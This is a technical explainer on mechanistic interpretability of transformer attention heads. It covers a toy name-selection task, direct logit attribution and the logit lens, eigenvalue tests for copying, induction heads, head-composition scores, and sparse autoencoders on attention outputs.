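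The four names that are absent from the prompt get nothing. For the correct name to beat them, $c$ has to be positive. The correct name also has to beat the repeated one, which requires

$$w_1 > w_2 + w_3 \quad \text{for "A B B"}, \qquad w_2 > w_1 + w_3 \quad \text{for "A B A"}$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2w_3$, which is impossible because attention weights are never negative, so one head can't always pick the name that isn't repeated. The best it can do is attend equally to the first two names and ignore the third, which gives the first two equal scores. Letting the copying strength vary from name to name doesn't help, because the same inequalities must then hold for the average strength.

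The first two names must each raise their own logit, while the third must lower its own. This is difficult for a single head because it applies the same OV matrix at every position. With two heads, one can add and the other subtract. The additive head puts half its attention on each of the first two names and copies them. The subtractive head puts half its attention on the third name, lowering that name's logit, and the other half on the start marker, from which it writes nothing.

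| Name | Additive head | Subtractive head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repeated | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both heads write 20 times as strongly, the correct name has a logit of 10 and the other five have logits of 0, so the correct name's probability is 0.9998.

This solution works without giving the six names independent directions, which a head of width 4 cannot do. The repeated name cancels exactly, leaving half of the correct name's vector. Even if the six name vectors are evenly spaced on a circle, which takes only two dimensions, the correct name's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any of the others.

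Because the attention weights are fixed, the solution amounts to a different set of skip-trigrams for each position. Adhikari writes that a skip-gram model cannot do the task, but that is true only if its effects don't depend on position.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

To compare a trained model with this solution, we need to know how much each head adds to each logit. Direct logit attribution answers that by applying the unembedding to each head's output separately, as in the worked example with "red" and "blue". Without normalization the split is exact, but a head's credit for the logit difference depends on which wrong answer one chooses. Here are the contributions in the hand-made solution:

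| Wrong answer | Additive head | Subtractive head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated name | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An absent name | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the additive head, the correct name would tie with the four absent ones. If we compared only the two names in the prompt, we would miss this effect and conclude that the head does nothing.

Adhikari avoids this problem by projecting each head's output on two directions, correct plus incorrect and correct minus incorrect, where "incorrect" means the repeated name. If a head adds $a$ to the correct name and $b$ to the repeated one, the projections are $a + b$ and $a - b$. A large sum means the head promotes both names over the absent ones, and a large difference means it separates them. In the hand-made solution, the additive head has a sum of 1 and a difference of 0, while the subtractive head has a sum of −0.5 and a difference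 of 0.5.

The logit lens, a related tool, applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream after each layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing to the stream. Ignoring normalization, direct logit attribution breaks down the change in logits from one layer to the next.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, used both tools on an eight-layer transformer that they had trained on 2.7 million puzzles to solve Sudoku. Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box of the grid or to a group of three boxes. Direct logit attribution showed that these heads lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of missing digits. This is the same kind of subtraction as in the names task.

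The logit lens works only as far as the intermediate layers use the same directions as the output. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens, which first passes each layer's residual stream through a learned linear map, gave sensible predictions at earlier layers. An unreadable early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not yet made progress on the answer.

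### What training found

Adhikari's one-head model behaves as the inequalities predict. It attends about equally to the first two names and gives each a probability of about 0.5. Its OV circuit strongly raises the logit of the name it attends to and slightly lowers the logits of the others.

The two-head model gets all 60 sequences right. One head attends almost equally to the first two names, and its output lies closest to the sum direction, so it matches the additive head. The other gives half its attention to the third name and, averaged over all sequences, almost a quarter to each of the first two. Its output lies closest to the difference direction. Adhikari calls this head contrastive and notes that its output also has some component along the correct name and along the sum. If the head only subtracted the repeated name, its component along the sum would be negative and as large as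 its component along the difference. So the trained head probably raises the correct name as well as lowering the repeated one.

The eigenvalues of the OV matrices fit this reading. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a direction that the head copies, and a negative one to a direction that it reverses. Adhikari summarizes them as

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. The additive head scores 1. The contrastive head scores 0.55, with half its eigenvalues positive and half complex with negative real parts, so it is not a pure subtractor either.

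The QK matrices score −0.06 for the additive head and −0.65 for the contrastive head, and their most negative eigenvalues are about −5.2 and −17.5, respectively. Adhikari takes this as a sign that the contrastive head suppresses attention more strongly. I give this little weight because only the last position's output matters in this one-layer model, and the query there is always the same. The model therefore uses each QK matrix with just one destination vector, while the eigenvalues describe how the matrix acts on many directions that never occur as the destination.

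Two further tests separate the effects of name and position. In one, Adhikari replaced every name's embedding with the average of all six, so that only their positions differed. The additive head still attended equally to the first two positions, while the contrastive head attended mostly to the third. Position alone is therefore enough to make the contrastive head attend mostly to the third name, and the names' identities reduce that attention.

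The other test was to train the same architecture without position information. This model reached about 70% accuracy and gave the correct name an average probability of about 0.67. Without position information, the last position can use only which names occur and how often. That is enough to determine the answer, since the correct name is the one that occurs once, but the trained model did not make full use of this information. On average, both of its heads attended most to the correct name. Adhikari reports this result without explaining it.

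### How attention can seem to depend on the order of the names

When Adhikari separates the two orders, the contrastive head appears to attend to the third name and to whichever earlier name differs from it. This is puzzling, because it looks as if the head compares the third name with the first two. In a one-layer model, each key depends only on one token and its place. With a constant query, the attention score of name $X$ in place $j$ is a sum of a name part and a position part, $n_X + p_j$. The ratio of the weights on the first two names is then

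$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = e^{\,n_A - n_B + p_1 - p_2}$$

which doesn't involve the third name at all. For a given A and B, changing the third name cannot move attention from the first place to the second. This also strengthens the argument against a single head. If it copies all names equally, it fails even when it attends to some names more than others, because for the same pair it would need $w_1 > w_2$ in one order and $w_1 < w_2$ in the other.

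The likely explanation, which Adhikari does not discuss, is that averages over many pairs of names hide what happens in a single sequence. Suppose the contrastive head ranks the six names, and the higher-ranked name in the prompt gets nearly all the attention. If that name occurs twice, the position part favours the third place.

| Higher-ranked name | Attention in "A B B" | Attention in "A B A" |
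|---|---|---|
| A | First place | Third place |
| B | Third place | Second place |

Each name is the higher-ranked one in half of the pairs. Averaged over pairs, the head gives half its attention to the third name and half to the correct name in either order, which is the pattern Adhikari reports. But in any single sequence, it attends to only one place.

Such a head can also solve the task together with the additive head. When it attends to the third place, the higher-ranked name is the repeated one, so the answer is the lower-ranked name. When it attends to the first or second place, the answer is the higher-ranked name. Because value vectors include position information, the head can raise the logits of all low-ranked names when it attends to the third place and of all high-ranked names otherwise. The additive head prevents any absent name from having the highest logit. This works for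 all 60 sequences, and the contrastive head would need a width of only 1.

A fixed ranking of the names could also explain the odd result without position information. If the higher-ranked name occurs once, it gets all the attention, and if it occurs twice, each occurrence gets half. On average, the correct name gets half the attention and each copy of the repeated name gets a quarter, so the head would seem to find the correct name even though it only applies a fixed ranking. Attention patterns for individual sequences would show whether the trained heads work this way.

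*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a precedent in a one-layer, two-head attention-only model. Each input contains two signal tokens from the numbers 1 to 4, and the model has to output an arbitrary number assigned to that pair. One head learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order. A head attends to a low-ranked token only when no higher-ranked token is in the prompt, so it can leave out every answer that would require one. Each head raises the logits of several possible answers, and only the correct answer gets a boost from both. So heads can convey information about tokens they do not attend to, as in the previous section's example of competition for attention.

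### Two layers with one head each

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head of width 8 per layer, which performed about as well as the two-head model. Its second layer depends on the first layer's output, although the model could have used the same solution as the two-head model, with one layer adding and the other subtracting. Adhikari tested this dependence by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, values or keys, one at a time.

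| Input without the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy | Sequences still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | about 0 of 60 |
| Values | 93.33% | 4 of 60 |
| Keys | 26.67% | 44 of 60 |

So the model relies mostly on query and value composition. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 credits query-key interactions instead, which doesn't match these numbers. The size of the drops is harder to interpret. Guessing between the two names in the prompt would give 50% accuracy, so a model that gets nearly everything wrong has not just lost information. The subtraction also gave the second layer inputs unlike any it saw in training.

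The attention patterns suggest that the names are compared at the third name's position. In the first layer, this position attends differently in the two orders, which is possible because its query contains a name that the head can match directly against the earlier names. In the second layer, the final marker attends mainly to the third name's position and can pick up the result there. A one-layer model cannot compare the names this way because only the marker's query affects its output.

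### What the sixty sequences leave open

Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score is for sequences the model had already seen. The two-head model has more than 400 weights, so it could have partly memorized the answers instead of learning a rule that works for all names. Training on some of the pairs and testing on the rest would help distinguish memorization from a general rule, though with six names the test set would be tiny.

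The fixed template also makes the task easier, which matters for comparisons with GPT-2. The third name is always the repeated one, so the model never has to detect repetition. The hand-made solution subtracts whichever name is third, so on the sequence "A B C" it would subtract C even though no name repeats. In ordinary text, names can appear anywhere, and a model has to identify which one is repeated. Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models may be overly complex because those models have to handle many tasks. That may be true, but some of GPT-2's extra heads do work that this template makes unnecessary. Adhikari acknowledges that the study doesn't show how the circuit would perform on longer or more varied sequences, or when the two heads take on their roles during training.

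### Direct attribution in deeper models

In the one-layer models nothing comes after the heads, so a head's direct contribution to the logits is its entire effect. In deeper models, direct logit attribution leaves out whatever later components do with a head's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error. The final normalization rescales every contribution, an error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. An MLP layer can turn a head's output into something that favours the answer, and the head gets no direct credit for this. The last two errors are worst for heads in early layers.

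*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states that direct attribution credits each part of the logit to the last component that wrote it, rather than the one the information came from. In one of the paper's models, from the Qwen family, 14 heads account for half of the direct effect on the answer and 46 account for 80%. In another, SmolLM3, 8 heads account for half and 45 for 80%.

A head can also get credit that it doesn't deserve. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in the third layer remove about 91% of what one first-layer head writes. They measured this with the projection ratio

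$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the vector $a$ contains all of $b$ and 0 if it contains none. With $a$ the residual stream and $b$ the first-layer head's output, the ratio stays near 1 until the third layer's heads act, and then falls to 0.12. When Janiak and colleagues kept the head's output out of the value inputs of the erasing heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. So the later heads read what the early head wrote and write its negative, which confirms the clean-up role that Elhage and colleagues had suspected.

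Direct attribution counts the writing and the erasing as two separate contributions. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom" over "top", and direct attribution credits the early head with part of the difference. But replacing the head's input with 300 unrelated texts hardly changed its measured contribution, so the head was not using the prompt to choose "bottom". The same replacement strongly affected four other high-scoring heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and combining direct attribution with activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. They found this erasure for one head in one small model, so their result doesn't show how common the problem is.

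Cancellation also affects how many components seem to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the logits of 18 models into contributions from individual MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads. In the median model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to seven times the net contribution in its favour. Between 3,000 and 200,000 components account for a single prediction when counted by absolute size, but only dozens do when counted against the net contribution. In a model Oskin trained with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction.

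Oskin also tested the smaller count by intervention, because dividing by the net total doesn't prove that the opposing contributions are irrelevant. The model still predicted the same token with only eight components kept at the position of the prediction and all others there set to zero. With eight random components kept instead, it never did so in 115 predictions.

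## Reading a head's role from its weights: copying, previous-token and induction heads

Direct logit attribution is computed on a particular prompt, and its result may not hold for other prompts. A head's weights are the same for every prompt, so they can show what the head would do with tokens that haven't been tested. In an attention-only model, a natural first step is to look at the largest entries of the full OV matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, whose columns correspond to attended tokens and rows to possible next tokens.

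Elhage and colleagues read one-layer models this way, listing for a given source token the next tokens with the largest OV entries and the destination tokens with the largest entries in the full QK matrix. Most heads used much of their capacity for copying, in which attending to a token raised that token's own logit and, to a lesser degree, those of similar tokens. The QK entries were largest for destinations where the copied token could plausibly come next. Some entries make sense only if you know how the tokenizer splits words. The tokenizer stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", so some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

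QK entries are comparable only within one destination token, because adding the same number to all of a destination's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged. A large entry for one destination may therefore affect attention less than a small entry for another.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

The full OV matrix is too large to read entry by entry, but its eigenvectors and eigenvalues can summarize it. An eigenvector $v$ of a matrix $M$ is a direction that $M$ only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For the full OV matrix, $v$ is a weighted set of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this set raises the logits of the same set. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs. For example, an eigenvector might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular words. If its $\lambda$ is positive, attending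 to either group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found a strong excess of positive eigenvalues in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, and the largest entries of these heads also looked like copying. The calculation is cheap because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Instead of a matrix with 50,000 rows, one can use the 64-by-64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$. For the one-dimensional head that chose between "red" and "blue" in the worked example, this is a single number:

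$$W_V W_E\, W_U W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} = 2$$

It is positive, as it should be for a head that raises the logit of whatever it attends to.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove copying, however. Take a vocabulary of only "red" and "blue" and the OV matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the eigenvalue score from the previous section is 1, the maximum. Attending to "red" adds 4 to the logit of "red" and subtracts 2 from that of "blue". But attending to "blue" adds 3 to "red" and subtracts 1 from "blue", so this head promotes "red" whichever token it attends to. The eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are nearly parallel. A matrix with positive eigenvalues can lower the logit of the attended token only when its eigenvectors are not at right angles.

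The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit, so a positive sum guarantees copying only on average. Other measures include the diagonal entries themselves and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures all agreed in Elhage and colleagues' models, but none of them fits every case. In slightly larger models, some heads carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in a reasonable sense even though no individual token gets copied.

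### Copying scores in larger models

In a model with MLP layers, the residual stream at a token's position changes before a later head reads it, so the raw embedding poorly approximates the head's input. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) adds the first MLP layer's output to the embedding before applying the OV matrix, and reports that this works better. With this method, the paper identifies one head that maps an object to its broader category and another that tends to copy.

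Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the OV matrix to test every head in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B. They listed pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals, and scored each head by the share of pairs in which the second token ranks among those the head promotes most for the first. For copying, the two tokens are the same, and in most of the models the token must rank first. A head qualifies for a relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right, a threshold low enough that a head labelled as a copier may fail on most tokens.

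The scores predict behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B, on prompts such as "This is a document about England", a head's score correlated with its actual output at 0.73 for copying and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.36 for turning a word into its last letter. Elhelo and Geva also switched off the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 at a time in Pythia 12B, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing random heads.

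| Task | Full model | Without the highest-scoring heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Removing so many heads at once shows that the group matters, but not what each head does. The method finds few heads in early layers, perhaps because these layers do not yet write in terms of output tokens. It also ignores the QK circuit, so it cannot show when a head would attend to the tokens it can copy.

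### Heads that attend to the previous token

Some heads attend by position rather than content. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, a head attends mostly to the current or the previous token. Their models encode position with sine waves, so moving one token along the text rotates the position encoding. $W_{QK}$ can include the rotation that aligns the query at one position with the key at the position before it.

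To find previous-token heads, researchers usually average each head's attention to the previous token over many texts or over random tokens. The heads they find seldom attend only to that token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model's strongest previous-token head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most other heads in the same layer attend there at least weakly.

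Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. One query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, raise the attention score at short distances in several heads at once. At longer distances they have little effect or lower it. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so the behaviour belongs more to the layer than to any one head. The heads seem to read from largely different subspaces, which might let the layer carry more information about the previous token than one head could, but the evidence for this is weak.

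### Scoring which heads work together

A previous-token head becomes more useful when a later head reads what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues measure this with a composition score. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, it is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{(2)}\|_F\; \|W_{OV}^{(1)}\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ in its place. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one can write. Unrelated heads still score above 0 because random subspaces overlap a little. If the directions of the two matrices are random, the squared score averages $1/d$ for a stream of width $d$, so a typical value at width 768 is $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. Elhage and colleagues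 subtract the average for random matrices of the same shape.

The original figure for a two-layer model in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed one clear pattern, key composition between a single previous-token head and several second-layer heads. A later correction explained that the software had reordered the matrix products to save time, which leaves traces and eigenvalues unchanged but not Frobenius norms. As a result, the figure accidentally measured how much a later head's query draws on the subspace that the earlier head writes to, which is especially large for induction heads. The corrected figure keeps the link to the previous-token head and shows some additional composition, including two of the second-layer heads also relying on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

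### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads in this pattern are induction heads. After "A B C A", they predict "B", because "B" followed the earlier "A". The residual stream at the first "A" contains information only from that position and earlier ones, so it contains nothing about the "B" that comes next. The head therefore has to attend to "B" itself, which requires information that "A" came just before it.

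The previous-token head supplies this by writing the identity of the preceding token at each position, in a subspace separate from that of the current token. The induction head's query then matches the current token against keys from the subspace that holds each position's previous token. The table follows the example through both layers, with illustrative attention scores. The sequence begins with a start marker, as Elhage and colleagues' inputs do. Without it, the first "A" could attend only to itself, and the previous-token head would wrongly record "A" as its own previous token.

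| Token | Previous token, written by layer 1 | Layer 2 score from the last "A" | Layer 2 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 4 | 0.018 |
| A | Start | 0 | 0.0003 |
| B | A | 8 | 0.981 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.0003 |

If the OV circuit adds 10 to the logit of a token that receives all the attention and writes nothing for the start marker, the logit of "B" rises by 9.8 and no other logit rises by more than 0.01. One position earlier, at "C", no key matches because "C" has not appeared before, so the start marker gets 95% of the attention and the head adds less than 0.2 to any logit.

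*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) separates the second layer's work into prefix matching, which is the attention to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and the copying of the attended token. Each leaves a trace in the weights. Copying shows up in the full OV matrix, as before. Matching shows up in the key-composition term

$$W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E$$

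whose rows stand for the current token and whose columns stand for the token before the source. Its diagonal should be large and positive. All the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. They had picked out these heads by their large composition scores, but a norm contains no information about sign, so the positive eigenvalues are additional evidence.

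Induction can also work through query composition. In a model such as GPT-2, which keeps position information in the residual stream, an earlier head can attend to the previous copy of the current token and fetch its position. The later head can then use that position in its query to attend to the token after that copy. A low key-composition score therefore doesn't rule out an induction head in such a model.

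### The test on repeated random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of this account because a head could also predict "sat" after "cat" from word statistics. Elhage and colleagues gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. On the repeats, the induction heads attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. No training text looks like this, so the heads must follow a rule that works for arbitrary tokens.

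*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the test itself to define an induction head, because reading weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. A head counts as an induction head if it matches prefixes and copies on repeated random tokens, whatever its weights look like. The paper's larger claim, that such heads account for most in-context learning, needs other evidence.

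As a result, the term "induction head" has both a behavioural and a mechanistic meaning. *Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes the two and leaves open whether the mechanism explains most of what these heads do or is "only a small part of what's going on". A high score on random tokens shows what a head can do when nothing else is useful, which may be very different from what it usually does.

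### The same heads described with features

The eigenvalue tests describe heads in terms of tokens, but a head may also move information about grammar or topic. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restates the mechanisms in terms of features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one property. For a property X, the feature prev(X) means that the previous token had X, and say(X) pushes the model towards an output with X.

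| Circuit | What it does |
|---|---|
| OV circuit of a copying head | Turns X into say(X) |
| OV circuit of a previous-token head | Turns X into prev(X) |
| QK circuit of an induction head | Matches X at the destination with prev(X) at the source |
| OV circuit of an induction head | Turns X into say(X) |

This explains why the eigenvalue test works in small models. A token's embedding is roughly its X, and its row of the unembedding is roughly its say(X). A head that turns each X into its own say(X) therefore has a full OV matrix with large positive numbers on the diagonal and little elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are positive. The test may miss copying when the important features are not single tokens. Anthropic presents the note as informal thinking and reports no new measurements in it.

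Under a second rule in Olah's version of the QK circuit, if Y came just before the current token, the head attends to a source that has Y two places before it. This helps when a token has had more than one successor, a problem that *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) raises for words like "the". If a text contains "drink the tea", then "read the book", and then "drink the", a minimal induction head finds "the" before both "tea" and "book" and splits its attention evenly between them. A head that also matches "drink" attends more to "tea".

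To do this, the model needs a record of the token two places back, prev(prev(Y)). A previous-token head could produce it by copying a prev(Y) that an earlier layer had written, or a head could attend two places back directly. A two-layer model has only one layer before its induction heads, so only the second method is possible. This fits Elhage and colleagues' corrected figure, where the extra link goes to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

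### Virtual heads and the limits of value composition

Two heads linked by value composition act as a virtual attention head. If two heads in successive layers each gave 60% of their attention to the previous token, their virtual head would give at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% to the token two back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend exactly two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this. Virtual heads could also attend to, for example, the subject of the previous clause, with one head finding the clause and the other its subject.

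There are also many possible virtual heads. GPT-2 small has 380,160 possible chains of three heads in different layers, 40 times the number of pairs. An ordinary head can move 64 dimensions of information, more than it needs to convey whether a text is in the past tense, so virtual heads might be well suited to such small jobs.

In the two-layer model, however, the earlier test with frozen attention patterns showed that virtual heads hardly matter. That result doesn't depend on composition scores, so the software error did not affect it. When Elhage and colleagues divided the single-head terms by layer, they found that the second layer's heads mattered more. The first layer is still important, because this division counts the benefit of attending to the right position toward the second layer, even when a previous-token head made that possible.

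### Finding connected heads in larger models

Composition scores work less well in GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads shown by other experiments to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This is probably because heads can communicate through one or two of 64 dimensions, which barely changes a score for the whole matrix.

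Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 rank-one components, and scored each component separately. The score linking one component of a layer 8 head to the queries of a name-copying head in layer 9 stood out by five standard deviations. Deleting the strongest component from heads like the one in layer 8 usually weakened the later head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The method revealed narrow channels for query and value composition, but not for the key composition between previous-token and induction heads.

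Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace part of the trouble to the way the composition score weights directions. A few directions with large singular values can dominate it, even if the two heads' subspaces overlap little elsewhere. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores the size of the weights and compares only subspaces. For key composition, these are the subspace that the earlier head's $W_O$ writes to and the one that the later head's $W_K$ reads from. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

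$$\text{PK} = \|U^{\top} U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Two subspaces that share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10, and identical subspaces score 64. Random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about $64^2/768 = 5.3$.

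In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel identified the links from both leading previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these links and was noisier elsewhere. For GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads and checked whether heads with known roles appeared near the top. They counted 36 of the model's 144 heads as having known roles, mostly from work on indirect object identification. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one.

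| Part of the later head compared with the earlier head's output | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| Keys | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| Values | 0.215 | 0.289 |

The composition score is close to chance for queries and values. The projection kernel does better throughout, though two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity score higher on values (0.409 and 0.428). The projection kernel's average was also higher than the composition score's in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

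This test counts a pair of known heads in a measure's favour even if the two never interact, so a good result doesn't show that the measure finds the right connections. The projection kernel also gives low scores to some established connections, including those from heads that detect a repeated name to the keys of heads that help suppress it. It is therefore better suited to suggesting which heads to examine than to confirming a circuit.

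Head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small stood out in a comparison of head weights because its value weights overlap with what many earlier heads write, and its output overlaps with what many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran the model and found that this head attends mostly to its own position, so it may relay information from earlier heads to later ones. But the residual stream already carries that information forward, so it is unclear what the head adds.

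## Splitting what heads write into features

Researchers can assign a head a role, such as copying or prefix matching, by reading its weights. This works best when each head has one role and each role belongs to one head, but both assumptions often fail. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. A head with several unrelated roles is called polysemantic. Several heads can also share one behaviour, as with attention to the previous token in Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model. If those heads also do other things, the behaviour is in attention superposition.

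### How two heads can share three behaviours

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a toy model that Anthropic researchers built to make attention superposition occur. The model had to learn more skip-trigrams with the same source token than it had heads, so it could not give each one its own head. A single head mixes up such skip-trigrams, as in the earlier example with "keep".

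Suppose a layer with two heads has to learn "keep … in mind", "keep … under wraps" and "keep … at bay". When the heads attend fully to "keep", head 1 adds 10 to the logit of "mind" and 7 to the logit of "wraps", while head 2 adds 7 to the logit of "wraps" and 10 to the logit of "bay".

| Current token | Head 1's attention to "keep" | Head 2's attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "wraps" | Added to "bay" |
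|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| under | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 9.8 | 7 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The layer favours the right word each time. But after "under", head 1 alone would favour "mind" and head 2 alone would favour "bay". Someone who studied the heads one at a time would conclude that neither has learned "under wraps".

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for units that don't depend on how the model divides its work among heads. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

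$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either off or active with a positive strength $f_i$. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions $d_i$. In the standard version, training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes the strengths towards zero. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the TopK version, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each input.

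The objective doesn't measure meaning, so the method relies on the hope that the model's activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. If they are, a sparse reconstruction should recover those directions.

### What attention layers write

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end, before the multiplication by $W_O$. In GPT-2 small this gives 12 blocks of 64 numbers. Each feature direction therefore also has one block per head, and the lengths of the blocks indicate how much each head contributes. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

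$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If the blocks for two heads have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the heads get 57% and 43% of the credit. These shares are the same for every prompt. For a particular prompt, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution, which splits the encoder's weights into blocks the same way and computes how much each head adds to $f_i$ before the ReLU. If the attention pattern is held fixed, each head's contribution also splits into one term per source token.

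They measure sparsity by L0, the average number of active features, and accuracy by the share of the loss recovered when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{normal loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}}$$

Across the layers of GPT-2 small, the number of active features (L0) ranges from 3 to 21, and the share of the loss recovered ranges from 76% to 99%. The researchers judged about 80% of 30 randomly sampled features per layer to be interpretable. Results were weaker for layer 6 of Gemma-2B, with 90 active features, 75% of the loss recovered and 66% of sampled features judged interpretable. The loss-recovered percentages are not directly comparable between layers, because setting a more important layer to zero increases the loss more, which makes the same error look smaller.

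Kissane and colleagues found three families of features in every model they studied. Some features respond to local context, such as being inside a question, and others to the wider topic, such as a text about pets. The third family consists of induction features, each of which predicts one particular token. For example, a feature in a two-layer model predicts "board" when the word that preceded an earlier "board" appears again. When this feature activated strongly, the text almost always matched that pattern. In a million tokens, it failed to activate on 68 that matched, but "board" would have been a poor prediction there, often because another token was a stronger candidate for induction. The team found hundreds of such features, each for a different token.

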